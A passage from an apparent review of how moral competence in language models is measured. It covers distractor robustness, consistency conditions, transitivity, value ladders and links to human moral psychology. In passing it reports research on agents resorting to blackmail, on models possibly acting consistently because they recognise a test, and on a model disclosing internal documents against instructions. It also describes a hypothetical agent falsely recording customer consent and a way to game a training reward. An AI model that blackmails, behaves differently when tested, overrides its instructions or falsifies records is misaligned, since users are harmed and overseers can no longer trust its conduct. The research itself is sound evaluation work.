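The models can evidently identify more relevant points than they include in their analyses. But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the experts' criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Either small models can already identify almost everything that matters in these dilemmas, or the task is too easy. A long list of general points about stakeholders, consequences and honesty would overlap with the experts' criteria for nearly any dilemma. Researchers could check this by comparing each model's list with the experts' criteria for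 an unrelated case. If the list still covered 70% of those criteria, the high figures in the table would be much less impressive.

To show that models match experts at this task, we would also need to know how much of one expert's list another expert would cover, which Zhu and Lazar did not measure. They found that the models' lists contained more than twice as many unique criteria as the experts' lists. However, about four-fifths of the surplus were criteria about practical wisdom, framing and the limits of one's knowledge, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Meeting these criteria can be a sign of a good analysis, but many would apply to any case. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts had slightly more unique criteria than the models.

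Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the experts' criteria are too demanding or badly worded. Some combine two requirements, for example that a solution be both suitable and humane. The best evidence comes from 5,181 pairs of criteria that made similar points, one written by an expert and the other by a model. The same responses met the experts' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4% of the time. Wording alone can therefore make a noticeable difference, although the two versions did not always mean exactly the same thing.

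They also had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas. It judged that 44% broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good responses would include. It proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some increase was inevitable, because general criteria are easier to meet. For example, a criterion might require a response to notice that a dying patient's son will inherit her house. If the new version only requires the response to consider the family's interests, a response that does so but overlooks the inheritance will pass.

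Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 69.7 before the rewriting and 89.0 after it, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.2 and 89.9. Zhu and Lazar suggest that models of all sizes acquire much of the relevant knowledge in pre-training. But a test that scores these two models almost the same is a poor way to find out which reasons better. The low scores on *MoReBench* and the high scores after the rewriting are both weak evidence of how well models reason.

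### Do irrelevant details mislead models?

Since the experiments by Kilov and colleagues, two larger studies have tested how irrelevant material affects models, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed mildly emotional stories or pictures before moral questions. A negative story might describe a foul smell, and a positive one a pleasant picnic. They took the idea from psychology experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

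In one task, the model had to choose between an action that followed a moral rule and one that broke it. Its score was $p_f/(p_f + p_v)$, where $p_f$ is the probability it gave to following the rule and $p_v$ the probability it gave to breaking it. Negative stories lowered the average score of Llama 3.2 3B by more than 30 percentage points, even in clear-cut cases like whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run.

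The emotional content explains only part of this. Neutral and positive stories also lowered Llama's score, and in clear-cut cases the average difference between negative and neutral stories was at most a little over 10 points for any model. Three of the four models Shaw and colleagues tested had only three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no clear effect on the two tasks about judging other people's behaviour.

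Letting models reason first reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In one case, Qwen3 4B reasoned that a bad experience with a roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. The model was apparently, at least in part, predicting what someone would do instead of judging what they should do.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) found that eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, handled noise well. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases that combine moral concerns such as harm and fairness with settings such as work and personal relationships. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without added noise. The noise was either irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history or one of the 30 stories Shaw and colleagues had used.

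The researchers did not want language models to grade each other's lists, which they compare to having students mark each other's homework. They used a separate program to turn each feature into a vector, so that features with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity. If $A$ is the list for the clean case and $B$ the list for the noisy one, the score is the average similarity between each feature in $A$ and its closest match in $B$:

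$$S(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \max_{b \in B} \cos(a,b)$$

The researchers also calculated the scores in the other direction. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The number of features often changed, but their content seemed to stay much the same. As a check, the researchers tested a model with only half a billion parameters, and several of its scores were close to or below the average for unrelated cases.

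Scoring higher than unrelated cases do is a weak test. Suppose a model lists five features of a clean case. When noise is added, it finds four of them again, each at a similarity of 0.86, but misses the fifth, whose closest match scores only 0.61. The average is (4 × 0.86 + 0.61)/5 = 0.81, which matches the scores of some models in the study. But the missing feature might be an elderly neighbour's confusion, on which the case depends. A more useful standard would be the similarity between two lists for the same clean case, which would show how much the lists differ without noise.

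Kilov, Guyot and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by producing the same generic list every time. The comparison with unrelated cases would catch a model whose lists were all identical, since they would score 1 there too, but not one that repeated the facts of each case without distinguishing the important ones. Haas and colleagues also recommend checking whether answers change when a relevant fact does, but the study tests only changes to irrelevant facts. As evidence that models do well on clean cases, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues cite earlier work, including the ratings collected by Aharoni and colleagues and Dillion and colleagues, so the weaknesses of those ratings matter here too.

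| | Kilov and colleagues (2025) | Shaw and colleagues (2026) | Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three small models and GPT-4.1 | Eight newer models, set to reason at length |
| Cases | 12 stories with little moral vocabulary | About 2,100 scenarios, questions and forum posts | 1,000 cases with strong moral vocabulary |
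| Task | Analyse the case in five steps | Choose an action, or judge someone else's | List the relevant features |
| Scoring | People's preferences between two responses | Change in the probability of each answer | Similarity of the lists |
| Result | Three models worse than people at noticing relevant features | Shifts of up to 30 points in a small model | Content of the lists mostly stable |

Better models probably explain some of the conflict, especially since they had time to reason, which also helped in the experiments by Shaw and colleagues. The cases differed at least as much as the models did. For MORPH-1K, the researchers used a dictionary of moral words to choose the clearest examples of each moral concern, while the 2025 study deliberately removed such words. Words like "betrayed" make it easier to find the morally important fact in a noisy story.

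The scoring matters too, because a model can notice a fact without acting on it. After reading about a foul smell, Llama might correctly list the hit-and-run victim's injuries and still choose to walk away. The results of the two 2026 studies are therefore compatible. The distractor stories can't explain the difference in their results, since both studies used the same ones. Researchers could learn more by giving GPT-5.4 plain-language cases, with and without noise, and asking it for both the relevant features and a decision.

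### Reasonable by whose standard?

Measuring the quality of reasoning requires a standard for what counts as good reasoning. Most of the papers in the survey treated people's judgements as the truth. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, and that combining their opinions can produce an incoherent result. Suppose three raters consider whether a doctor should break confidentiality to warn a patient's wife that the patient may be violent. The first thinks the patient is dangerous and that danger would justify a warning. The second agrees that he is dangerous but thinks confidentiality matters more. The third thinks danger would justify a warning but doesn't believe he is dangerous. By two votes to one, they conclude that the patient is dangerous, that danger would justify a warning, and that the doctor should not give one.

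Snoswell and colleagues instead expect a model to be reasonable. It should give verdicts within an acceptable range, support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. Their survey counts ten papers that assessed the first of these, whether verdicts were reasonable, but later describes the question as untouched.

The standard is open to dispute. Snoswell and colleagues take it from John Rawls, who, they note, applied it more narrowly, to politics. Someone who believes moral questions have correct answers can accept that reasonable people disagree about euthanasia but deny that their answers are equally good. People will also disagree about where the acceptable range ends. Almost all the theories behind the surveyed tests come from Western philosophy and psychology, so a model that seems reasonable by those tests may not seem reasonable elsewhere.

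These disputes matter less when a model's reasoning is clearly bad. People who disagree about whether a transplant patient's age should count can agree that medical urgency matters and hair colour does not. The better recent models seem to recognise such clear differences in written cases, which is evidence of analytical competence, though Kilov, Guyot and colleagues themselves caution against inferring practical competence from it. A hospital could use such tests to reject a model that ignored urgency. But if two models both wrote reasonable analyses and ranked the patients differently, the hospital could not use the tests to decide which one to trust.

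## Can moral competence be measured by consistency alone?

The main attraction of measuring consistency is that people who disagree about the answer to a dilemma can still agree that a model's answers should not contradict each other. A hospital that cannot tell which of two models ranks transplant patients better can check whether each model gives the same ranking the next day, or after a clerk rewords the patients' notes.

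Libert and colleagues argue that every proposal for aligning AI assumes the system has a coherent policy, whether the proposal is to follow people's combined preferences, the operator's intentions, or principles that come out of a fair process. A system with a coherent policy gives the same verdict as long as the morally relevant features of a situation stay the same, and can respond when those features change. The definition of moral competence by Haas and colleagues leads to a similar requirement. If a model reverses its verdict because someone reworded the question, the morally relevant considerations did not settle the verdict.

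### Four conditions for a coherent policy

In one dilemma by Libert and colleagues, the model works as a support agent for a smart-home company, which has told it to flag customers whose plan does not suit their needs. A confused elderly customer has already turned down an upgrade because they could not afford it. The model can recommend the upgrade or not, and the researchers treat both choices as defensible.

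The scene had five wordings and five price levels, from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The model ran 100 times on each of the 25 combinations, and its recommendation rate for a combination is the share of those runs in which it recommended the upgrade. In the formulas below, $\bar p_j$ is the average recommendation rate over the five wordings at price level $j$.

Verdict stability means that the wording makes no difference:

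$$S = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{v_j}{0.30}}$$

Here $v_j$ is the variance among the five wordings' rates at price level $j$, minus the variance that chance would produce, and 0.30 is the largest variance five rates can have. If a model always recommends the upgrade under three wordings and never under the other two, its stability is almost zero. If the five rates are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% at every price, its stability is 0.73, which is fairly high for a spread of 40 percentage points.

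Monotonicity means that the rate does not go back and forth as the stakes rise. A model may hold steady or change its mind at some price, but it should not change it back. If $T$ is the total movement of the rate over the four steps, $N$ is the difference between the first and last rates, and $e$ is the back-and-forth movement that chance would produce, then:

$$M = \frac{N}{T-e}$$

$M$ is 1 when the back-and-forth movement is small enough to be due to chance. For rates of 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% and 30%, the total movement is 1.0, the net movement is 0.6 and $e$ is about 0.06, so $M$ is 0.64.

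Decisiveness means that the model does not choose as if by tossing a coin:

$$D = 1 - 4\times\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\bar p_j(1-\bar p_j)$$

A model that recommends the upgrade 50% of the time at every price scores 0 for decisiveness, one that recommends it 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that always or never recommends it scores 1. A model that always waits for a human also counts as decisive.

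Pareto viability means that the model does not choose an option when everyone involved prefers another one that it is allowed to take. To test this, the researchers added facts that settle the dilemma. In some versions, the person who looks after the customer's affairs requests the upgrade. In others, the company has ruled out such sales to vulnerable customers. If $c$ is the share of these runs in which the model makes the right choice, then:

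$$P = 2c-1$$

Guessing gives 0, and being right 80% of the time gives 0.6. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four results, with a negative $P$ counted as zero:

$$C = \left(S\times M\times D\times \max(0,P)\right)^{1/4}$$

A model with stability of 0.8, monotonicity of 1.0, decisiveness of 0.2 and Pareto viability of 0.6 scores 0.56, while the ordinary average of those four numbers is 0.65. A zero on any condition makes the whole score zero, because Libert and colleagues consider all four necessary.

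The formulas produce some odd scores. A model that recommended the upgrade in three of the 500 runs at the second price, and in none of the other 2,000, would get zero for monotonicity and so zero overall, although it did the same thing 99.9% of the time. Decisiveness also overlaps with stability, because the researchers calculate it from rates averaged over the wordings. The model that always recommends the upgrade in three wordings and never in the other two has an average rate of 60% and a decisiveness of only 0.04, even though it gives the same recommendation every time it sees a given prompt.

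### Nine models in three jobs

In the second dilemma, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. The threatened harm rises from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. In the third dilemma, a prospective customer asks a financial service about its data policies. The model's instructions tell it to be helpful but to link to the online policy instead of answering directly. The data range from a name and email address to medical records.

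Including the versions that settle each dilemma, there were 3,500 trials per dilemma and 10,500 per model. The table shows the nine models' overall scores and the largest difference that wording alone made to a model's rate.

| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest effect of wording (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 |
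| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

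The effect of wording is the best-supported result. In one dilemma, Claude chose the action 99 percentage points more often under one description than under another description of the same facts. A tester who used only one description could have reported either verdict as Claude's settled view, depending on which description they used.

The ranking of the models means much less. Gemini's average has a standard error of about 0.23, slightly more than the gap between the first and last models. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that three dilemmas are few and say they wanted to demonstrate a method, not rank models. The scores also don't seem to reflect a single trait of consistency. Models that did well on the chemical leak tended to do worse on the data policy (correlation −0.58), though nine models are too few to rule out chance.

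Two models with opposite habits scored almost the same on the data policy, as they should if the measure is neutral between those habits. Claude almost always answered the customer's question, while Kimi followed the company's instruction 85% to 90% of the time. But Claude's overall score was 0.81 even though its Pareto viability on this policy was only 0.43, which means it chose wrongly in more than a quarter of the cases with a clear answer. It gave the customer details from internal documents even after the legal team had said that the documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

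A high score also requires less sensitivity to relevant facts than the definition of a coherent policy suggests. Several models that scored near 1 on the chemical leak did what the engineer asked whether the leak threatened a school or almost nothing. Monotonicity permits this, so only Pareto viability requires a model to respond to a relevant fact. A model that always gives the same answer would be right in half of the settled cases, so its Pareto viability and overall score would be zero.

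A model can also behave consistently because it recognises a test. Libert and colleagues first reworded a published scenario in which an AI trading agent is tempted to use inside information. Llama 3.3 broke the law in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version of the scenario. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS never did so in 27,000 trials. They may refuse insider trading in general, or they may have learned to refuse it in this particular scenario. The second possibility was one reason the researchers wrote new dilemmas.

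Libert and colleagues suggest two explanations for the effect of wording. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording partly hides, or it may have no policy apart from its reactions to particular wordings. Averaging over many versions of a question should reveal an underlying policy if there is one, but it can also make a model appear to have a policy when it has none.

### Can a model rank wrongs?

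Suppose a model judges that throwing a cat across a room is worse than cheating in a marathon, that cheating is worse than mocking one's own company in front of competitors, and that mocking the company is worse than throwing the cat. It might defend each judgement well, but together they form a cycle. No scale of wrongness could produce all three, because each act would have to score higher than itself. Choices without cycles like this are transitive.

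Wasson and colleagues tested five models for transitivity with short descriptions of wrongs like these. The descriptions came in six groups, ordered from most to least severe. Each group had one act for each of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care, which makes 21 pairs. Each model compared every pair in both orders, choosing the worse act, so the study produced 60 sets of choices (5 models × 6 groups × 2 orders). The researchers recorded the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as the first token of its answer, instead of asking repeatedly.

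Because these are probabilities, the researchers needed to decide how much variation a transitive chooser may show. They used three models of transitive choice.

| Model of transitive choice | What it requires | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility model | One ranking agrees with each choice at least 50% of the time | 36 |
| High certainty model | One ranking agrees with each choice at least 90% of the time | 8 |
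| General random utility model | The choices could come from drawing a ranking at random from several transitive ones | 13 |

The third model allows for a chooser who sees a case from several moral outlooks, but some choices that fit the first model still don't fit this one. Suppose an AI always judges the cat-thrower worse than the cheat and the cheat worse than the employee, but judges the cat-thrower worse than the employee only half the time. These choices fit the first model because one ranking, with the cat-thrower worst and the employee least bad, agrees with the AI's choice on each pair at least half the time. They don't fit the third because, if the AI were drawing from several rankings, all of them would have to rank the cat-thrower worse than the cheat and the cheat worse than the employee, so it would always judge the cat-thrower worse than the employee.

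Wasson and colleagues describe the structure they found as partial and unstable. GPT-5.2 did best: 10 of its 12 sets met the weak utility model and six met the high certainty model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 never met the high certainty model. Still, 36 transitive sets out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose between the acts in 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, or 0.24%, are transitive, so random choices would probably not have produced a single transitive set.

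Some of this structure may have nothing to do with morality, though. If the seven acts always appeared in the same sequence, a model that always picked the first act in each pair would produce a perfectly transitive ranking, and would reverse it when the researchers swapped the acts in each pair. Grok's answers to one group looked much like this. It ranked harm to an animal as the worst wrong in one order and the second-least serious in the other, and most of the other rankings also reversed.

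In 26 of the 30 comparisons, swapping the acts changed the ranking or the cycles that prevented one. This is a strict standard, because even two neighbours changing places counts as a change. The ends of the rankings were steadier. Violations of physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that had a ranking.

#### How averaging can create a ranking

When the researchers averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models now had a transitive ranking and met the general random utility model. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people had done in an earlier study. Yet none of Gemini's individual sets had met the general random utility model, and for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact.

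The invented numbers in the table show how two cycles can average out to a neat ranking. Each percentage is the probability of judging the first act worse.

| | Cat-thrower or cheat | Cheat or employee | Cat-thrower or employee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 90% | 90% | 30% | A cycle |
| Second set | 30% | 30% | 90% | The reverse cycle |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% | Cat-thrower, cheat, employee |

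Anyone who saw only the averages in the last row would think the model had a mild but orderly preference. Researchers often average moral judgements this way, so the finding matters well beyond this study.

Averaging the two orders of a pair is not misleading, because it removes a preference for the first position, which has no moral meaning. Averaging different groups of acts is harder to justify, because a model may have good reasons to rank mild disloyalty and severe disloyalty differently. The researchers did both at once. Averaging only the two orders within each group would have shown how many rankings remained after the effect of position was removed.

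The shared ranking may also be weak evidence about principles. People had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than the violations of loyalty in every group, so a model could produce the same highest and lowest ranks by judging the severity of each act.

### Better and worse versions of the same thing

If a model would rather a town have a decent hospital than a new railway, it should also prefer an excellent hospital to the railway. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this idea with "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a better version of the same outcome than the one before. The researchers compared every rung of 100 ladders with the same 30 other statements, making each comparison 20 times.

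For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A model's main score is the percentage of its curves that never fall. A curve that rises from 10% to 90% fails if it dips from 50% to 48% on the way. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, and an untuned version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest, 10.1%. The table shows the models tested both with and without reasoning.

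| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

When comparing two rungs of the same ladder directly, the models nearly always chose the higher one. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0% of the time, yet more than half of its curves had a dip. It could evidently identify the better version in a direct comparison, but it did not apply that ranking reliably when comparing each version with something else.

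Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps and that larger models are not more coherent. The second conclusion contradicts earlier work by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who found that coherent values emerge as models grow. Reasoning produced large gains for the three GPT models and small gains for Claude and Nemotron, but GLM-4.5 scored about nine points lower with reasoning.

A flat curve never falls, so a model can also pass if the rungs don't affect its answers. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed on 80.1% of its curves, but only 58.0% of all its curves showed a statistically significant rise, so at least 22% passed without clear evidence that a better rung made any difference. Some of these passes may be reasonable, because an outcome can be so important that even its worst version outweighs the railway. But the score doesn't distinguish a firm priority from indifference to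 the details.

The ladders may explain some of the dips. The researchers had GPT-5.5 check whether each step on 146 draft ladders was a clean improvement in a single property. Only nine clearly passed and 22 clearly failed. The researchers kept inconclusive ladders if they passed two other checks. The topics are also broader than morality. Of the 100 final ladders, 29 are about US politics and 15 about personal finances, compared with 11 about human well-being. Ajayi and colleagues found the most incoherence on contested subjects such as religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the contradictions in their training data. That explanation is plausible, but only one ladder was about religion and three were about personal freedom.

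### Comparing models with random choice

Economists have a similar test for shoppers. A shopper who buys apples when she could have afforded pears seems to prefer apples. She contradicts herself if she later buys the pears when she could have afforded the same apples. Seror (2025) applied this test to 39 models from October 2024 in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*.

The models rated their agreement with five statements on a scale from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 160 rounds, the models could choose only from a list of 100 combinations of answers. The lists forced trade-offs between answers, as a budget does between purchases. An index from 0 to 1 measured how consistent a model's choices were, with 1 meaning no contradictions. Seror then compared each model's choices with 1,000 sets of random choices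 from the same lists.

Seven models scored higher than at least 95% of the random sets. Chance alone would have produced only about two such models, and Seror takes the result as a sign of approximately stable moral preferences. But for five other models, more than 95% of the random sets scored at least as high as the model. Ties may explain some of these results, but the test may also be measuring something other than moral preferences. A Llama model with only a billion parameters passed, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

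The best score was 0.417, far from perfect consistency. Seror explains that the scores are lower because the list often lacked a model's preferred combination. Seror also estimated each successful model's ideal answers, the ones it would give if nothing restricted its choice. These estimates ranged from 2.2 to 3.06, close to the middle of the scale, and random choices would probably have produced similar ones. One of the other models, Mistral Medium, answered that it had picked an option at random because it had no personal preferences.

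### Cruelty, rigid rules and other objections

A support agent might talk confused customers into buying an upgrade at any price unless the company forbids it. Its verdicts would be stable and fully decisive, and they wouldn't change as the price rose. It would also choose correctly in every settled case, because it would sell the upgrade when everyone wanted the sale and obey the company when it ruled the sale out. It would therefore score a perfect 1, even if it sold a confused pensioner an upgrade that took half their income.

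Libert and colleagues treat their four conditions as minimum requirements that a policy must meet before it makes sense to ask whether it is a good one. Wasson and colleagues similarly call transitivity necessary but not sufficient, since a process with no moral content could also produce a ranking. Ajayi and colleagues hold that a trustworthy agent's values must be reasonable as well as coherent. On this view, a consistency test can show that a system lacks moral competence, but not that it has it.

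Some of the conditions may not be necessary. Libert and colleagues chose dilemmas with two defensible options, yet they mark a model down if it chooses each option half the time. They argue that such a model is unpredictable and treats people in identical situations differently. But Wasson and colleagues included the general random utility model partly because a system with many users may need to represent several moral outlooks. They would accept a mixture of rankings in that case, but require a single firm ranking in high-stakes work governed by a protocol. Low decisiveness could therefore be acceptable in a model that advises the public on white lies, but not in one that allocates organs.

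Forced choices also create a problem for the ladders. Someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in medicine need not start preferring music because it would pay £100 more. If she has to choose each time, she may pick music on Monday and medicine on Tuesday, even if the orchestra improved its offer overnight. Her choices would produce a dip in the curve without showing that her values are confused.

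Rigid rules make high scores easier to get. Pattison and colleagues found that models often refused to help people evade unjust rules. A model that refused every such request would be perfectly stable, monotonic and decisive. Pareto viability wouldn't expose the problem, because it applies only when every relevant authority permits the better option. An authority that insists on an unjust rule doesn't permit breaking it.

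Libert and colleagues acknowledge that holding a firm preference is the easiest way to raise three of their four scores. Training models to score well could therefore make them follow rules rigidly, with a list of explicit exceptions, instead of responding to each case. Until someone tests whether this happens, they recommend using the conditions to evaluate models but not as a reward in training. Ajayi and colleagues are more optimistic and propose that future work use their ladders as a training signal. A model trained this way could easily earn the reward by producing a flat curve.

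No consistency test is completely free of moral assumptions, because researchers have to decide which differences between cases should matter. Libert and colleagues treat the company's instructions and the price as relevant and the wording as irrelevant, which almost everyone would accept. People would find it harder to agree on whether the customer's confusion should outweigh her own request for an upgrade. Consistency tests work best where people disagree about verdicts but agree about what is relevant.

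The experiments have limits that do not count against the idea itself. Wasson and colleagues read the first token of an answer, before the model could reason, and they could not test Claude because its token probabilities are not available. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly, though the mixed results for the ladders suggest that it would help some models more than others.

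People are inconsistent too. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which the order or wording of a moral question changed people's answers. They reply that whether a system's choices have any structure is a question about that system and needs no human benchmark. That is fair, but the comparison with people matters to anyone deciding whether to replace a person with a model. Libert and colleagues did not give their three dilemmas to any people, so it is unclear how much the wording would sway a human support agent. An earlier study with similar material does provide some evidence that human moral judgements are transitive.

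### How this differs from Lind's idea of consistency

Lind also treated moral competence as a form of consistency. His C-index does not depend on which stages a person prefers, so the objection about cruelty applies to it too.

Libert and colleagues vary the wording and the stakes, while Wasson and colleagues vary the order of the acts. Lind varies whether an argument supports the respondent's own opinion, which is a harder temptation to resist. A support agent that always sided with the company could get a perfect score on Libert and colleagues' test even if it dismissed every good argument the customer made. Lind's test would detect this, provided that somebody had first judged which arguments were good. However, the standard version of his test would not detect a model that rated both sides fairly but reversed its verdict when the dilemma was reworded.

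Lind also did more to connect his score to a theory. He built the test from hypotheses about moral competence, and considers it valid because studies have confirmed those hypotheses (Lind, 2020). The newer measures have no comparable record. A first step toward one would be to give the same models the dilemmas, the pairs of wrongs and the ladders, with arguments from both sides added to some of the cases. If consistency is a single ability, a model that does well on one of these tests should tend to do well on the others.

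## What should a competence score predict about a deployed model?

Even if all the consistency tests agreed, a hospital would still need to know whether a high-scoring model behaves better than a low-scoring one once it has access to the transplant list. Psychologists have been asking the same question about people since Kohlberg's early work. People with more advanced moral reasoning behave somewhat better, but with too many exceptions to predict one person's conduct from a score.

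### Moral judgement and action in people

In a study from the 1970s, a student gave people a questionnaire to fill in at home and a stamped envelope for returning it. She told them that she trusted them and that she would probably fail her research course unless she had every questionnaire back within a week. Everyone who reasoned at Stage 5 in Kohlberg's interview returned the questionnaire on time, as did more than 70% of those at Stage 4, but only about 30% of those at Stages 2 and 3. This fits Kohlberg's theory, though organised people may be better both at returning questionnaires on time and at answering an interviewer's questions.

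Most findings are less striking. The psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed research on moral reasoning and action in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980). Ten of the 15 delinquency studies he selected found that delinquent adolescents were at a lower stage of moral reasoning than others. According to *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action*, the correlations between moral reasoning and action in his review were consistently small.

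*Moral reasoning in adolescent offenders*, a later meta-analysis of 72 studies of people aged 11 to 20, reports an average correlation of −0.34 between moral reasoning and offending, so moral reasoning explains about 11% of the variation. Assuming groups of equal size and normally distributed scores, a randomly chosen non-offender would score higher than a randomly chosen offender about 69% of the time. That is better than chance, but too weak to justify sentencing anyone. Comparing offenders with non-offenders also can't show whether the weaker reasoning came before the offence.

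Some psychologists hoped to predict behaviour better with moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a meta-analysis of 111 studies, Hertz and Krettenauer (2016) found an average correlation of 0.22 between moral identity and moral behaviour, and concluded that moral identity predicts action no better than other psychological measures do. The correlation was larger in studies that relied entirely on self-reports. Comparing a model's test answers with its own account of its conduct is likely to inflate the correlation in the same way.

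Part of the problem may be that researchers compare general opinions with specific acts. In *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed studies of attitudes and found that they were strongly linked to behaviour only when the attitude and the behaviour concerned the same target and the same action. For example, a man's view of declaring the cash he earned in March is a better guide to whether he will declare it than his view of honesty in general.

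### Why good judgement is not enough

James Rest, who created the DIT, thought that moral action depends on four components: moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. For example, a nurse who notices that the drug records on her ward don't match the stock first has to realise that patients may be going without pain relief, which is moral sensitivity. She then needs moral judgement to work out that she should report the colleague she suspects, and moral motivation to put this ahead of their friendship. Finally, she needs moral character, which is the persistence and skill to go through with an unpleasant meeting and not back down when her manager gets annoyed. The DIT measures only judgement, because it describes the dilemma for respondents and doesn't require them to act on their answers.

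This explains why even a perfect test of judgement would predict action only modestly. Suppose 75% of nurses judge correctly that they should report the colleague, each of the other three components is present in 70% of nurses, and the four are independent. Then about 26% of the nurses report (0.75 × 0.7³). None of the nurses who judge wrongly report the colleague, yet the correlation between judging correctly and reporting is only 0.34, about the same as in the studies of young offenders. The percentages are invented, but they show that judgement can be necessary for action even when the correlation between them is low.

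For a language model, sensitivity and judgement correspond roughly to analytical competence, while motivation and character correspond roughly to practical competence. Motivation can mean which consideration prevails when the right action conflicts with finishing the task, and character can mean whether that consideration still prevails several hundred steps later, so neither word need imply feelings. Most of the tests described so far cover judgement, and a few cover sensitivity. If models are at all like people in this respect, these tests should partly predict conduct, and a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 would not be a failure.

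### Four predictions

An energy company wants an AI agent to handle overdue bills. The agent can offer a payment plan, add a late fee or order a disconnection. Several models have taken a test of moral competence, and the company wants to know what to expect from those with high scores.

| Prediction | What the company should see | What would count against the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Stable conduct when irrelevant details change | A customer gets the same treatment whether she writes in capitals or not | High scorers' decisions shift as much as low scorers' |
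| Appropriate change when relevant details change | The agent cancels a disconnection when it learns that the customer uses a dialysis machine at home | High scorers mention the machine when asked about it, but disconnect her as often as low scorers do |
| Transfer to unfamiliar cases | Models that did well on dilemmas about families and hospitals also treat customers well | Scores predict conduct only in cases that resemble the test |
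| Fewer violations in long tasks under pressure | With a target of 200 accounts and an hour left, the agent doesn't start recording consent that customers never gave | High and low scorers break rules equally often once the permitted options run out |

All four predictions are about differences between models, so refuting the measure would take a pattern of high scorers behaving no better than low scorers. One seriously bad decision by a high scorer would not be enough.

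The first two predictions should be tested together, since an agent that never disconnected anyone would pass the first and fail the second. Some published results suggest that current agents do badly on both. Libert and colleagues cite research in which giving an agent's tools more harmless-sounding names made dangerous behaviour significantly more likely. In another study they cite, an irrelevant change, calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name, had a larger effect on blackmail than removing the explicit conflict between its goals, even though that conflict bore directly on its reason for acting.

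A competence score should predict transfer, meaning how well a model acts in new kinds of situations, and this is what most clearly separates competence from a good record. A company can watch how an agent treats ordinary customers, so it needs a theory only to predict how the agent will treat customers the company has not thought of. Libert and colleagues found that success in one of their scenarios did not predict success in the others. This fits Ajzen and Fishbein's view that a narrow test of one action should predict that action best. A fair test of transfer would keep the moral considerations the same and change the setting. If a model recognised that a patient's confusion undermines her consent to an operation, it should also recognise that a customer's confusion undermines her consent to a payment plan. But a model may disconnect a patient because it doesn't know that a dialysis machine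 needs electricity, which is a failure of factual knowledge rather than moral competence.

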